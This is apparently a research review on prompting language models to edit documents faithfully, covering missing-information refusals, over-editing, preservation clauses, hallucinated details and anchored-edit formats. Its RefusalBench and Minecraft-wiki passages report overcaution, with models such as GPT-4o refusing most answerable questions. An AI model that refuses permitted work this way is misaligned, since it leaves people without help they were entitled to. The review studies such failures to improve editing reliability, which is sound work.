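*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested the effect of supplying passages from a wiki about the video game Minecraft. A program searched the wiki as it stood in March 2025 and gave the model five passages. For 300 of the questions, the answer was only on pages added later, so the model should have said it didn't know. On average across 27 models, some of them tested in two settings, models did so 56.4 percent of the time, compared with 17.1 percent without any passages.

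Related documents therefore help a model detect that a fact is missing, but not reliably. Individual results ranged from 13.0 to 87.7 percent, and neither newer nor larger models did significantly better. The test didn't include today's strongest models. Models could also use what they had learned in training, so the test was more lenient than a rule limiting them to the supplied documents.

*Domain-Grounded Evaluation of LLMs in International Student Knowledge* (2025) is closer to the fridge edit, because its questions include requests for requirements. Models received reference texts and answered the kinds of questions foreign students ask. When asked for requirements, some models listed extra ones that weren't in the references. Gemini models kept to the references best, while reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, tended to add details from outside them. The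 ranking depended on the scoring method, however. When answers were scored segment by segment, the reasoning versions of GPT were among the best.

### Placeholders and questions for the author

A model that may use only the supplied documents needs to know what to do when they lack a fact. If the source already has a usable word, such as "regularly", the model should keep it and put its question in a separate list. A placeholder makes more sense when the author has asked for new content. Suppose the request is to add a reporting deadline, and no document contains one. The model could write:

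> Staff should report readings outside 2–8 °C within [AUTHOR: what is the deadline?].

The author can find every such gap by searching for "[AUTHOR" before the handbook goes out. This search matters because a placeholder left in the text is worse for the staff than "promptly" was.

Some drafting tools ask the user for missing information. *In With the Old* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model compares a legal text with a list of requirements, identifies the missing elements, asks the user for them and inserts the answers.

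However, models don't consistently use an option to decline. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) took questions that models could answer from a document and introduced defects, for example by removing a necessary fact. The models could answer or return a code for the kind of defect, such as missing information. Claude Sonnet 4 did best with a single document, returning the right code 73.0 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did best with several documents, at 47.4 percent. A model that declined for the wrong reason got no credit.

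GPT-4o had the opposite problem. It failed to decline in only 4.3 percent of the defective single-document cases, but it refused over 60 percent of the questions it could have answered. When Thakur and colleagues tried the same documents-only prompt on their Minecraft questions, it made models decline many answerable ones. Declining too often is the less harmful mistake in an edit, because an unnecessary question wastes a minute and an invented rule can end up in force, but an author who gets forty unnecessary questions will stop reading them.

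RefusalBench tested models from 2025 and earlier, and newer models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions that they could decline to answer. When the correct answer was among the choices, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol declined 0.2 percent of the time, Claude models 36 to 49 percent and ChatGPT Astra 63.0 percent. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one raised these rates by only about five percentage points on average, so how often a model declined depended far more on the model than on whether a correct answer was available. Answering multiple-choice questions is different from editing, but an author can't assume that the source material has few gaps just because a model asks few questions about it.

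Models don't always act on it when they notice that information is missing. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that frontier models declined only 18.6 to 41.4 percent of questions that lacked necessary information, and that models may recognise the problem and still give a definite answer. Similarly, Nguyen and colleagues found that small models contain signals about missing answers but don't reliably use them.

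The format of the answer matters too. *PhantomFill* (2026) presents the same document and question in three ways: as a request for free text, as a form where every field accepts a reply such as "insufficient evidence", and as a form where the model must fill every field. According to its subtitle, models invent an answer when a form requires one. One compulsory field is for a representative quotation, though some of the inputs contain nothing to quote. A model may also invent quotations if an author requires one to support every change. The instructions should therefore allow "no supporting passage", and someone should check that each quotation appears in the document.

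Medical researchers have met the same problem when using models to collect results from published papers. Gong, Bang and Shin (2026) review this work in *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* and cite one study with a false-data rate of 5.2 percent, where models made up outcome values instead of marking them as missing. Most of the models studied are old, but an invented value in a table is no easier to spot now.

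### An early test with clinical trial protocols

In *From RAGs to riches*, Markey, El-Mansouri and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group (2024) studied how supplied guidance affects a long technical document. They had GPT-4 write the sections of clinical trial protocols that set out the endpoints (the outcomes a trial measures) and the criteria for who may take part. One version worked from its training alone, while the other could look up regulatory guidance, a database of registered trials and scientific papers. Each version wrote 140 sections covering 14 diseases.

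The guidance raised the score for what the researchers called clinical thinking and logic, meaning how closely a section followed the regulators' recommendations, from just over 40 percent to about 80 percent. The gain was larger for the eligibility criteria (33 to 86 percent) than for the endpoints (50 to 73 percent). For a tuberculosis trial, GPT-4 without the guidance excluded patients with HIV, diabetes, liver disease or kidney disease. The regulators' guidance recommends including such patients, though for some of them only "if feasible".

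The other reported gain is less clear. With retrieval, the references were correct and appropriate nearly 80 percent of the time. The abstract implies that plain GPT-4 scored 40 percent or less on the same measure, but according to the body of the paper, it had no score because it didn't supply references.

Markey and colleagues give good evidence that guidance makes a draft follow the guidance more closely, but neither result measures how much unsupported content the model added. The graders, one of which was GPT-4 itself, checked each section against a list of requirements, and no part of the score counted content that lacked a source. A section could follow every recommendation, cite real papers and still include an age limit that the model made up. The model was also drafting from a one-line request, so it had to produce new content.

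Reader satisfaction can't replace that count either. In 2023, Rinne, Brunner and colleagues gave ChatGPT-3.5 the notes from a meeting of 15 researchers and had it write a paper about the discussion (*A use case of ChatGPT*, 2024). Of the 12 participants who answered a survey, 11 rated the result positively and 11 agreed that it captured the key points. But the team found that some of the text had no basis in the session and had to revise it.

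### Wrong, outdated and unread files

A model can take a real fact from the wrong document. Thakur and colleagues describe a question about the Sulfur Cube, a recent addition to Minecraft. GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined to answer at first, but when it could search again, it found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that. Across all the models, allowing up to two more searches reduced correct refusals from 56.4 to 46.4 percent and barely improved the answers to other questions.

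In a clinic, the equivalent would be a temperature range that applies to the freezer, or to the fridge at another site. Requiring a quotation doesn't prevent this, because the quoted words do appear in the source. The reader has to check that the passage is about the same thing as the sentence. Labels describing what each document covers make this check quicker. Leaving out files irrelevant to the request also helps, because they do separate, measurable harm in longer editing jobs.

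Outdated documents can also lead a model to deny that newer things exist. One Minecraft question asked how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The correct answer was four, but the supplied pages predated the item and listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond versions. Gemma 4 31B replied that the text didn't contain the answer. Qwen3 32B said that copper horse armour wasn't a recognised item and would provide zero points. A model editing a handbook against last year's policy could similarly "correct" a reference to a new fridge or procedure. The author should remove old versions and date the rest. A warning that newer things may exist might also help, though Thakur and colleagues didn't test one.

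Sometimes the model never receives the document. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a blog post written by Claude, lists ordinary causes: a failed upload, a scanned PDF without readable text, a file cut off at a length limit, or a link behind a login page. The model may then write from the file name and its general knowledge. According to the post, OpenAI removed images from prompts and found that its o3 model still gave confident answers about them 86.7 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the later GPT-5. The rates may be different for documents.

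Even when a file reaches the model, its text can be garbled. Gong and colleagues report that GPT-4 extracted data with 68.8 percent accuracy when a program converted the PDFs automatically, and with 100 percent accuracy when people selected the text by hand. For a short policy, pasting the relevant text into the prompt avoids the problem. For longer files, the author can ask the model to copy the last sentence of each document before it edits anything, and can then compare those sentences with the originals. This check will usually reveal a missing or truncated file.

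## Writing the constraints into the prompt

An author who supplies the right documents still has to tell the model how much of the handbook it may change. "Make this clearer" sets a goal but no limits. The author can set limits by naming the passages that may change (scope) and asking the model to keep everything else (preservation). The author can also tell it not to alter items such as numbers and hedges, forbid additions such as deadlines, and allow it to leave a gap unfilled or change nothing.

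A model can break any of these rules because they are only text in its prompt. Researchers have measured how often models break some of them, but mostly in tasks other than editing a handbook.

### Limiting the scope

Limiting the edit to one passage is the easiest constraint to check, since anyone can compare the rest of the text with the original. It also leaves fewer places where the model can go wrong. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement*, had GPT-6-Luna rewrite paragraphs from machine learning papers to be more convincing to reviewers, under strict rules against changing the papers' claims. Of 4,712 single-paragraph edits, 70.5 percent passed automated checks of whether they followed the rules. In a pilot that rewrote whole papers, none of the 28 results passed. Those rewrites changed hedges and claims of novelty, or confused what the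 papers' authors had intended with what they had achieved.

Arithmetic could account for much of that gap. If every paragraph has a 70.5 percent chance of passing and the failures are independent, the chance that ten edited paragraphs all pass is

0.705¹⁰ ≈ 0.03

and for twenty paragraphs it is about 0.001. A model can therefore fail on nearly every long document without making more errors per paragraph. An author who wants one sentence clarified should name that sentence, even if the model needs the whole section for context.

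Limiting the edit to a named passage doesn't prevent unsupported changes within that passage, though. The fridge sentence was the one the author wanted edited, and the model made five unsupported changes to it.

### Asking the model to keep the rest

The best evidence for a preservation clause comes from code. Zhu and colleagues planted one or two bugs in each of 400 Python functions and asked models to fix them. Both versions of their prompt told the model not to change the function's signature (its name and inputs) or its written description. The versions differed only in that one ended with "Fix and complete my function" and the other added "but keep as much of the original code as possible".

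Their excess distance, d(M, C) − d(G, C), is the size of the model's change minus the size of the known repair. Suppose the broken function C has 100 tokens and the known repair G replaces one of them, so d(G, C) = 1/100 = 0.01. The model makes the same replacement but also inserts 25 tokens of input checks. Its version M has 125 tokens and is 26 token edits away from C, so d(M, C) = 26/125 = 0.208, and the excess is 0.198.

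The average result was close to this. Across 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the mean excess was 0.195 with the plain prompt and 0.131 with the added clause. In the 100-token example, unnecessary tokens would drop from about 25 to about 15. With the clause, the repairs also added 26.6 percent less cognitive complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow that rises with branches and nesting.

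When models fixing bugs were told to change less, the share of functions that passed their tests rose by 2.3 percentage points, to 83.7 percent. The pass rate rose in 40 of the 50 settings, and excess distance fell in all 50.

The clause helped some models more than others. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5's excess editing fell by nearly half, from 0.299 to 0.159. Claude Opus 4.7's fell only from 0.075 to 0.059 at the same effort because there was little to cut. Even with the clause, GPT-5.5 over-edited about twice as much as Opus did without it, so switching models can matter more than changing the prompt.

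The exact wording matters too. Zhu and colleagues tried other instructions on one smaller model, Qwen3-14B:

| Instruction added to the request | Mean excess distance | Functions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.123 | 79.0% |
| Keep as much of the original code as possible | 0.074 | 80.3% |
| Locate the bug, then fix it | 0.050 | 81.3% |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 0.035 | 80.8% |
| Change at most three lines | 0.024 | 79.3% |

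The three-line budget removed about four fifths of the excess. The pass rates differ by at most nine functions out of 400, too few to rank the instructions by success. Every known repair touched only one or two lines, so the budget never ruled out the right answer, an advantage that document editors seldom have.

"Locate the bug, then fix it" is easier to adapt to prose. An author could ask the model to list the unclear words in a sentence before editing it, and then to change only those words. This seems sensible, but the only evidence for it comes from one model working on code.

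Turning on reasoning or using a larger model does not replace the clause. Under the plain prompt, reasoning slightly reduced excess editing for most of the models that Zhu and colleagues compared. With the clause added, Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 edited less when they reasoned, while DeepSeek V3.2 edited more. In a family of Qwen coding models, larger versions generally fixed more bugs, but excess editing under the plain prompt rose from 0.108 for the 14-billion-parameter version to 0.127 for the 32-billion one.

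Models can also over-edit when the task isn't hard for them. They fixed 87.4 percent of the planted bugs that shifted the start or end of a slice (a selected part of a list) by one position, yet the average excess was 0.353, the highest for any kind of bug that Zhu and colleagues list. They suggest that such a bug is ambiguous, because a small slip can look like evidence that the function lacks proper safeguards. A word like "regularly" in a procedure may have the same effect.

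To see what the extra changes consisted of, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify the 530 largest over-edits among the working repairs of five models. A repair could fall into several classes:

| What the model did | Share of the 530 repairs |
|---|---|
| Added defensive checks or fallbacks | 64.2% |
| Solved the task again instead of patching the code | 63.2% |
| Changed the function's outputs or side effects | 34.7% |
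| Added features, such as extra plotting | 23.6% |
| Added backup resources or built-in data | 3.2% |

These are extreme cases, about 6 percent of all the working repairs. The share with defensive checks also falls to 53.0 percent without GPT-5.5's own repairs. Still, the classes have clear counterparts in documents. The calibrated thermometer is a kind of defensive check, since it guards against inaccurate readings, a problem the handbook's author never raised.

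Changed outputs are more dangerous because they can pass every test. GPT-5.5 fixed a bug in a function that was supposed to write its measurements of processor use as separate lines, but it collected the measurements into a single array, which could break any program that reads the file line by line. Similarly, a new deadline in a handbook can affect people who never see the edit, such as a manager who has to enforce it.

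Zhu and colleagues think models assume they are being asked for robust code, and that the clause corrects this by presenting the existing code as something to preserve. They didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits the result that the models that over-edited most also improved most.

### When the instruction is to rewrite

Abdulhai and colleagues seem to contradict this, reporting that models changed the meaning of essays even when told to make minimal edits. They used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021. An expert had commented on each draft and the student had then revised it, so the researchers could compare a model's revision with the student's, both based on the same comments.

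The researchers gave the drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with and without the expert's comments. Each model received five kinds of instruction: general revision, minimal edits, grammar corrections, completing the essay from its first paragraph, and expanding it. Another program converted each essay into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. The students' own revisions shifted their essays' embeddings slightly and in varied directions, while the models' revisions generally shifted them further and in a common direction.

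However, the "minimal" instruction was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count," which limits the length but doesn't protect the content. None of the five instructions contained a preservation clause, so the study is good evidence of what happens without one but can't show that one would fail.

The word "rewrite" may even have made things worse. Abdulhai and colleagues also measured how much word frequencies changed, on a scale where zero means no change. The students' revisions scored about 0.2 to 0.3. Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 0.476 when asked for a general revision with the expert's comments, but under the "minimal" instruction all three models averaged at least 0.57.

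Grammar-only instructions caused much smaller shifts. Without the expert's comments, each model moved the essays by about 0.01 on one embedding scale. With the comments, the shift was roughly 0.03 for Gemini and 0.04 for GPT-5 mini. The comments covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so the prompt combined a request for grammar corrections with reasons to change the argument. An author who pastes a reviewer's comments below a request to fix the grammar creates the same conflict, and should say which comments the edit should address.

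A small shift can still hide a serious error. The reversed comparison in the student's essay came from Claude 3.5 Haiku under the grammar instruction:

| | Reason given | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Student | The perks don't outweigh the cons | Perhaps America isn't ready for self-driving cars |
| Model | The drawbacks don't outweigh the benefits | America isn't ready until it can introduce them efficiently |

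The reason the model gives now counts against its conclusion. The model also added that the tension during the transition would last until production costs fell, which isn't in the student's passage.

The distance between embeddings is a poor measure of errors like this. Swapping the two sides of a comparison in a long essay barely changes its words or topic, so the distance may hardly change. Rewording the essay in a more formal style can move its embedding much further without altering a claim. The models did a lot of this rewording under the "minimal" instruction, cutting pronouns by 31 to 56 percent and using 40 to 87 percent more adjectives.

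A large distance shows that a model rewrote heavily, and the common direction suggests that different models edit in similar ways. Neither measures how many claims changed. The individual examples are better evidence of changed meaning, but they don't show how often it happens.

In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. Essays by people who had the model write much of the text were neutral 68.9 percent more often than essays written without it. People who mostly used it for information or advice wrote essays that resembled the unaided ones. Participants with access chose how to use the model, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But a model that only comments can't change a document, so an author can ask for comments and edit by hand any sentence where an error would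 be serious.

### Freezing numbers, hedges and claims

Yang and Wang gave the model much more specific instructions than a general request to preserve the text. They told it to keep every number, equation, citation, cross-reference and heading exactly. They also told it to preserve the strength of each claim and listed words it should not change, such as "may", "suggests", "aims to", "only" and "first". They prohibited it from presenting an aim as an achievement, adding or removing evidence, or moving text between paragraphs. It could change wording, transitions, emphasis and the order of sentences within a paragraph.

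A program first checked the items it could compare mechanically, such as numbers and citations, and 90.9 percent of the edits passed. The other 9 percent or so changed something the editing model only had to copy. Another model, GPT-6.1-Sol, then judged whether each edit preserved the meaning, claim strength, scope and attribution, and 70.5 percent passed both checks. According to the judging model, another 20 percent of the edits kept the copied items but changed the content in some other way. When the same editing model polished other papers in one pass, 74.8 percent of the changed paragraphs passed.

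Numbers are easier to protect than claims, because a number either stays the same or doesn't. A list of hedges that the model must keep covers only part of what determines a claim's strength. For example, changing "errors fell after the training" to "the training reduced errors" turns a statement about sequence into a causal claim without changing any word on the list.

The task may have made the rules harder to follow, since a paragraph often becomes more convincing when its claims get stronger. A request for clarity doesn't create the same conflict. The judging model also makes mistakes. A second model from another company agreed with it on 86.6 percent of a sample and was more lenient, so some of the rejected edits may have been acceptable. But one of the researchers read 30 items that only the judging model had accepted and found 13 of them invalid.

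Yang and Wang didn't run the same task without the rules, so their results can't show how many errors the rules prevented. But they found that a recent model at its highest reasoning setting can break detailed rules in a quarter or more of its paragraph edits, so anyone who uses such rules should expect to reject some edits.

### Forbidding additions and allowing gaps

An obvious way to stop a model from inventing details is to tell it not to add any. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) tried many versions of such a prompt while developing a product that writes clinical notes. They ran 18 experiments, most of them with GPT-4 writing notes from the same 25 transcripts of primary care consultations. Two doctors checked each note against its transcript. They marked unsupported sentences as hallucinations and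 missing relevant information as omissions, and classed an error as major if it could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

Two of the prompts show how hard it is to tell which clause helped. Both told the model "DO NOT ADD any content that isn't specifically mentioned IN THE TRANSCRIPT" and allowed it to write "[NOT MENTIONED]". The later prompt had a more detailed template and more rules, such as preserving quantities and recording which symptoms the patient didn't have. It also let the model give a problem's status as "unknown".

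| Errors in 25 notes | Earlier prompt | Later prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Major hallucinations | 4 | 1 |
| Major omissions | 24 | 10 |
| Minor omissions | 114 | 74 |

The ban on additions can't explain the improvement, because it was in both prompts. Asgari and colleagues credit the structure, the style rules and the "unknown" option, but they changed all three at once. The drop from four major hallucinations to one could also be chance, though the fall in omissions is more convincing.

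The same pattern appeared when they had the model fill in a structured record. Over four versions of that prompt, major omissions fell from 61 to zero, while hallucinations fell only from four to three. Rules about what a note must contain apparently helped the model keep information, but there were too few hallucinations to tell whether the rules reduced those too.

When the model first broke the transcript into short facts and then wrote the note from them, major hallucinations rose from 4 under the earlier prompt to 25, and major omissions rose from 24 to 47. This is a good reason not to have a model edit from its own summary of a document. It isn't a direct argument against asking an editing model to quote its supporting passages, because a person can compare a quotation with the source word for word.

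For editing, a specific ban is probably better than a general one. A model told to "add nothing" could still change "regularly" to "twice daily" if it treats the change as an explanation and not an addition. A ban on new frequencies leaves less room for that interpretation. The prompt's author can list the kinds of detail that models tend to add to procedures: figures, frequencies, deadlines, methods, equipment and criteria. This advice is based on the kinds of errors that models make, and no experiment in this report compares the two.

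The ban also needs an alternative for when a fact is missing, such as keeping the vague word and asking the author. Without one, the model has to either guess or fail to do what it was asked. Models use such options inconsistently, though, as Muhamed and colleagues found with questions that lacked necessary information.

A separate clause in the prompt can permit the model to make no change. A request to improve a sentence implies that something is wrong with it, so a model may change a good sentence just because someone asked. The code experiment can't show how well this permission works, because every function in it contained a bug.

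### Asking for accuracy

Telling a model to be accurate does not reliably keep it faithful to the source. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Even when explicitly asked for accuracy, most of the models drew conclusions broader than those in the originals. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26 to 73 percent of cases. All of these models are now old, but the newer ones in the study tended to do worse than the earlier ones.

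Asking for accuracy is therefore not a sufficient safeguard. To tell whether the request helps a little or backfires, we would need to compare the failure rates under an accuracy prompt with those of the same models on the same texts without it. Summaries also have to leave out detail, so an edit that keeps the full text should lose fewer of the qualifications that limit a claim.

The clinical prompts show no sign that dramatic wording was needed, though the evidence is weak. The earlier prompt included the sentence "Every decision you take is life or death and must be 100% accurate". The later prompt dropped it and produced fewer errors, but it still described accuracy as vital, and so much else had changed that dropping the sentence may have made no difference.

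If the aim is faithfulness, it is also better to list what the edit must keep than to ask for accuracy. "2–8 °C" is an accurate range for a vaccine fridge, so a request for accuracy doesn't forbid adding it and might even encourage it. For a research summary, the list could include the people studied, the conditions and the hedges. For the fridge sentence, it includes "should" and "outside the safe range".

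### Why the results differ

These studies disagree less than they appear to, because they tested different instructions. Zhu and colleagues asked models to keep the original, which led to smaller edits, while Abdulhai and colleagues asked for rewrites of a similar length, which led to large ones.

They also measured different things. Excess distance counts every unnecessary token, whether or not it matters, whereas Yang and Wang's checks reject a whole paragraph if one hedge changes. A paragraph that loses only the word "may" would have an excess distance close to zero and still fail their checks. The fall from 0.195 to 0.131 therefore shows that models made smaller edits, but not that they made fewer harmful ones.

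Code is probably easier to edit faithfully than prose. A bug is usually separate from the rest of a function, so a model can fix it and leave everything else alone. In prose, the words that need to be clearer are often the ones that express the author's commitment. In the fridge sentence, "regularly" is the vaguest word, but it also shows how strict the author decided to be.

Some of the difference may come from the models. With the same plain prompt, the mean excess in the code experiment ranged from 0.060 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.438 for GPT-5, both with high reasoning. Abdulhai and colleagues tested three smaller, cheaper models, and stronger models may behave differently.

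A better test would give current models the same documents with and without a preservation clause, and have people count the unsupported changes. Until then, the clause is worth including because it takes one line and didn't make any of the code models tested edit more. But its effect on meaning in ordinary documents is uncertain.

### A prompt for the fridge sentence

Suppose again that the author supplies the storage policy with its line on vaccines, and that the sentence is about the vaccine fridge. A full prompt could look like this:

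> Make the sentence marked EDIT clearer for new members of staff.
>
> 1. Change only that sentence. The rest of the section is for context.
> 2. Keep its wording wherever clarity doesn't require a change.
> 3. Keep "should". Don't make any statement stronger or weaker.
> 4. Keep the condition that staff report only readings outside the safe range.
> 5. Don't add a temperature, frequency, deadline, method, piece of equipment or criterion unless the storage policy gives it for this fridge and this task. If it does, quote the passage.
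> 6. If a word is vague and the policy doesn't settle it, keep the word and ask me. Ask at most three questions.
> 7. If your edit means that another sentence should change too, don't change it, but tell me which one.
> 8. If the sentence needs no change, return it as it is.
>
> EDIT: Staff should check the fridge temperature regularly and report readings outside the safe range promptly.
>
> REST OF THE SECTION: [paste here]
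>
> STORAGE POLICY: [paste here]

Each rule targets a particular change:

| Rule | Change it should prevent |
|---|---|
| 1. Only that sentence | Edits elsewhere, such as to the rules for the kitchen fridge |
| 2. Keep the wording | Needless rewriting, such as turning the sentence into four bullet points |
| 3. Keep "should" | "Should" becoming "must" |
| 4. Keep the condition | Staff having to report every reading |
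| 5. No unsupported details | "Twice daily", "with a calibrated digital thermometer" and "within 30 minutes" |
| 6. Keep the word and ask | A guess in place of "regularly" or "promptly" |
| 7. Report other sentences | A contradiction between the new sentence and the rest of the section |
| 8. Allow no change | An edit made only because the author asked for one |

A faithful answer to this prompt would be:

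> Staff should check the fridge temperature regularly. If a reading is outside 2–8 °C, they should report it promptly.

The model should also quote the line about vaccines and ask how often staff should check and how quickly they should report. If the author had left out the policy, the model would follow the same rules by keeping "the safe range" and asking for the temperature.

Most of these rules don't mention the fridge, so the author can reuse them for other sentences. Rules 3 and 4 name the words and conditions that matter in this sentence, so the author has to rewrite them for each new one. Writing them takes a minute and makes the author decide what the sentence should commit the staff to. The evidence for the prompt as a whole is indirect. Rule 2 has the strongest support, and that support comes from code.

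### When the constraints are too tight

Strict rules can also prevent changes that the document needs. Yang and Wang asked their model to remove one experimental result from each paper by deleting only whole paragraphs. Only 102 of 198 deletions passed the automated checks, partly because some removed more than the named result and others left the paper incoherent.

One of the researchers then inspected 20 of the deletions that had passed and judged six invalid. All six left a problem in the remaining text, such as an empty heading or a count of experiments that was no longer right. Because the model could delete only whole paragraphs, it could not correct the count.

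The same thing can happen in the handbook. If the author asks for hourly checks but limits the edit to one sentence, a later reference to "the daily check" will stay as it is. Rule 7 exists for this reason, but a model can overlook such a sentence. If the author already knows that a change will affect other passages, it is better to include them explicitly in the scope of the edit: "Also update any sentence in this section that says how often staff check the fridge."

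Freezing items can also preserve mistakes. If the handbook has a typo such as "2–80 °C", a model that follows a rule to keep every number will leave it uncorrected. The author can ask the model to report suspected errors without correcting them.

Length limits are the least precise of these tools. The three-line limit worked well for bugs that needed one or two lines, but a request to reorganise a procedure could need fifty. A model under a tight limit must then exceed it or leave the edit unfinished. The author could set the limit after seeing a list of proposed changes, when it is clearer how much the edit requires.

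## Getting the changes back as separate edits and a change log

If a model returns only its changes to the handbook, a program can keep the rest of the source document as it was and reject any change outside the permitted sentence. If the model returns a complete new version instead, the author has to check that it didn't change any other sentence.

### Four forms of output

| Form | What the model generates | What happens to the rest of the document | Main weakness |
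|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten document | Every word of the new version | The model regenerates it | Any sentence may change |
| Anchored edits | For each change, an exact quotation from the document and its replacement | A program leaves it alone | The quotation may match nothing, or several passages |
| Patch file | Removed and added lines, often with line numbers and some unchanged lines | A program leaves it alone | Models make mistakes in the notation |
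| Tracked changes | Depends on the software | It stays as it was, next to the marked deletions and insertions | Word records only the edits made while tracking is on |

Patch files come from programming, where lines are short. In a text file of prose, a line is often a whole paragraph, so a patch that changes "should" to "must" may remove the paragraph and add it back with that one word changed.

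Models also make more mistakes in some notations than in others. In *Diff-XYZ*, Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues (2025) gave models the old and new versions of 1,000 real code files and asked them only to write down the difference. GPT-4.1's output reproduced the new version exactly in 95 percent of cases when it used search-and-replace pairs, which are anchored edits, and in 81 percent when it used the standard patch format. For GPT-4o the figures were 73 and 41 percent. GPT-4.1 nano, a very small model, did far better with patches, at 50 percent against 7 percent with search-and-replace.

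Glukhov and colleagues suspect that patches are harder because the model has to get line numbers and lengths right as well as the change itself. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) instead attributes the difficulty to the unchanged lines that patches include for context. All of this evidence concerns code, and newer models may handle both formats well, but none of it is a reason to prefer patches for prose.

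### How a program applies an anchored edit

Anthropic's *Text editor tool* documents the procedure for Claude models:

1. The model returns the exact passage it wants to change, and a replacement.
2. A program searches the document for the passage and counts the matches. Spaces and line breaks have to match too.
3. If there is no match, the program changes nothing and returns an error, so that the model can correct its quotation.
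4. If there are several matches, the program changes nothing and asks for a longer quotation.
5. If there is exactly one match, the program replaces it and saves the file.

Suppose the model proposes replacing "the safe range" with "2–8 °C", but the handbook also uses that phrase for the kitchen fridge. The program finds two matches and stops. The model then quotes "report readings outside the safe range promptly", which occurs once. An author working in a chat window can do the same check by hand, by searching for the quotation in the word processor and making sure it appears only once.

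Everything outside the quoted passage stays the same, character for character, which also helps when several people are working on a file. In Chen and colleagues' example of the retitled paper, an anchored edit to the title, applied to the current file, would have kept the colleague's new section. If the colleague had changed the title too, the program would not have found the quoted title and would have reported an error.

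However, the procedure doesn't check the replacement text. An edit that changes "regularly" to "twice daily" can match once and apply cleanly even though the source doesn't support it. In OpenAI's *Apply Patch*, the guide to a similar tool, the sample patch renames a function from "fib" to "fibonacci" but also adds a comma to the end of one line. In Python, that comma changes the type of value the function returns, and the program in the guide would crash. The comma may be a typo, but a program that applies patches would still copy it into the file.

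The guarantee also covers less of the document when the quoted passages are longer. If a model quotes a whole page and returns a new one, the guarantee covers nothing on that page. An edit can also change the meaning of text it leaves untouched. If the handbook defines "safe range" on its first page, changing that definition changes the meaning of every rule that uses the term.

### Quotations that match nothing, or too much

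A search-and-replace edit can fail when the text it quotes appears more than once in the document. Liu applied edits with known correct results as search-and-replace pairs, and only 81 to 94 percent, depending on the test set, reproduced the correct text. The format caused these failures, because some quotations matched more than one place. The test documents included meeting notes and a scientific abstract as well as code. Checklists and policies built from a template probably have the same problem, since they repeat whole phrases.

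Line numbers remove the ambiguity, but errors in them are worse because a program can't detect them. A wrong line number still points to a real line, whereas a wrong quotation usually matches nothing. When Liu randomly shifted the line numbers in correct edits by up to one line, the share of exact results fell from 100 to 15.48 percent. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a format that includes both the line number and the line to remove, so a program could check one against the other.

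Some tools search less strictly when an exact match fails. The editing tool in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) tries nine matching rules in turn, starting with an exact match. An early rule ignores spaces at the ends of lines, which is harmless in prose. A later one uses the first and last lines of the quotation to find candidates, and when there are several, it can accept one whose middle section is only 30 percent similar to the quotation's. Two procedures in a handbook could easily begin and end alike and differ only in their temperatures, so the tool could edit the wrong one. For documents, it seems safer to ignore only differences in spacing and in the style of quotation marks, which word processors often alter.

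### Changes that must spread

If the author asks for hourly checks, the handbook may need edits in three places, including the later mention of "the daily check". The model should return a separate anchored edit for each, because replacing every "daily" would also change the reference to daily cleaning. In an equivalent case in code, a single response in the Copilot format renames a parameter, updates two later lines and corrects a related file.

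OpenAI advises developers to decide whether one failed patch should cancel the whole set or whether the other patches should still be applied. For the edits about hourly checks, cancelling the set is better, because a handbook with "hourly" in one place and "daily" in another is worse than the old one. Developers can apply unrelated corrections one at a time.

The program should also check every edit's quotation against the original document before applying any edits, and reject edits whose quoted passages overlap. Otherwise one edit may change words that a later edit quotes, or create a second match for the later edit's quotation.

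Separate edits and a change log don't show passages that the model missed, so the author should search for the old wording afterwards, including variants such as "once a day".

### Limiting the number and size of edits

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RINI*, combined anchored edits with strict limits to correct research proposals in which language models had presented an established method as new. Showing the model the earlier paper while it wrote wasn't enough, because it identified the paper as relevant in 137 of 175 proposals but gave it proper credit in only 61.

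RINI (Research Idea Novelty Inspection) works in two steps. A model first lists the proposal's claims, quotes the words in the earlier paper that cover them, and checks whether any difference that the proposal claims is really new. It then returns at most four edits, each an exact quotation with a replacement. A program rejects the whole set and keeps the original if the edits break any of these rules:

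- Each quotation must occur exactly once, be no longer than 1,100 characters and not overlap another.
- No replacement may be empty, or longer than 1,600 characters or three times the original passage, whichever is greater.
- The edits may replace at most 35 percent of the proposal's characters, with a minimum allowance of 300.
- The result must keep at least 75 percent of the original word count.
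- No quotation may contain the phrases "evaluation plan", "proposed mechanism" or "methodology".

Du and colleagues compared this with two policies in which the model returned a complete proposal. All three policies started from the same 360 proposals, 240 of which clearly needed correction. Five people judged the revisions, one person to each, without knowing which policy had produced them.

| | Self-Revision | Retrieve-and-Revise | RINI |
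|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier paper supplied for the revision | No | Yes | Yes |
| Form of output | Complete proposal | Complete proposal | Up to four edits |
| Successful repairs among the 240 | 11.7% | 39.1% | 72.2% |
| Revisions with a new error about credit or novelty, out of 360 | 16 | 29 | 0 |
| Revisions that kept the technical method, out of 360 | 359 | 344 | 358 |

(The repair rates give each of the 30 research topics equal weight.)

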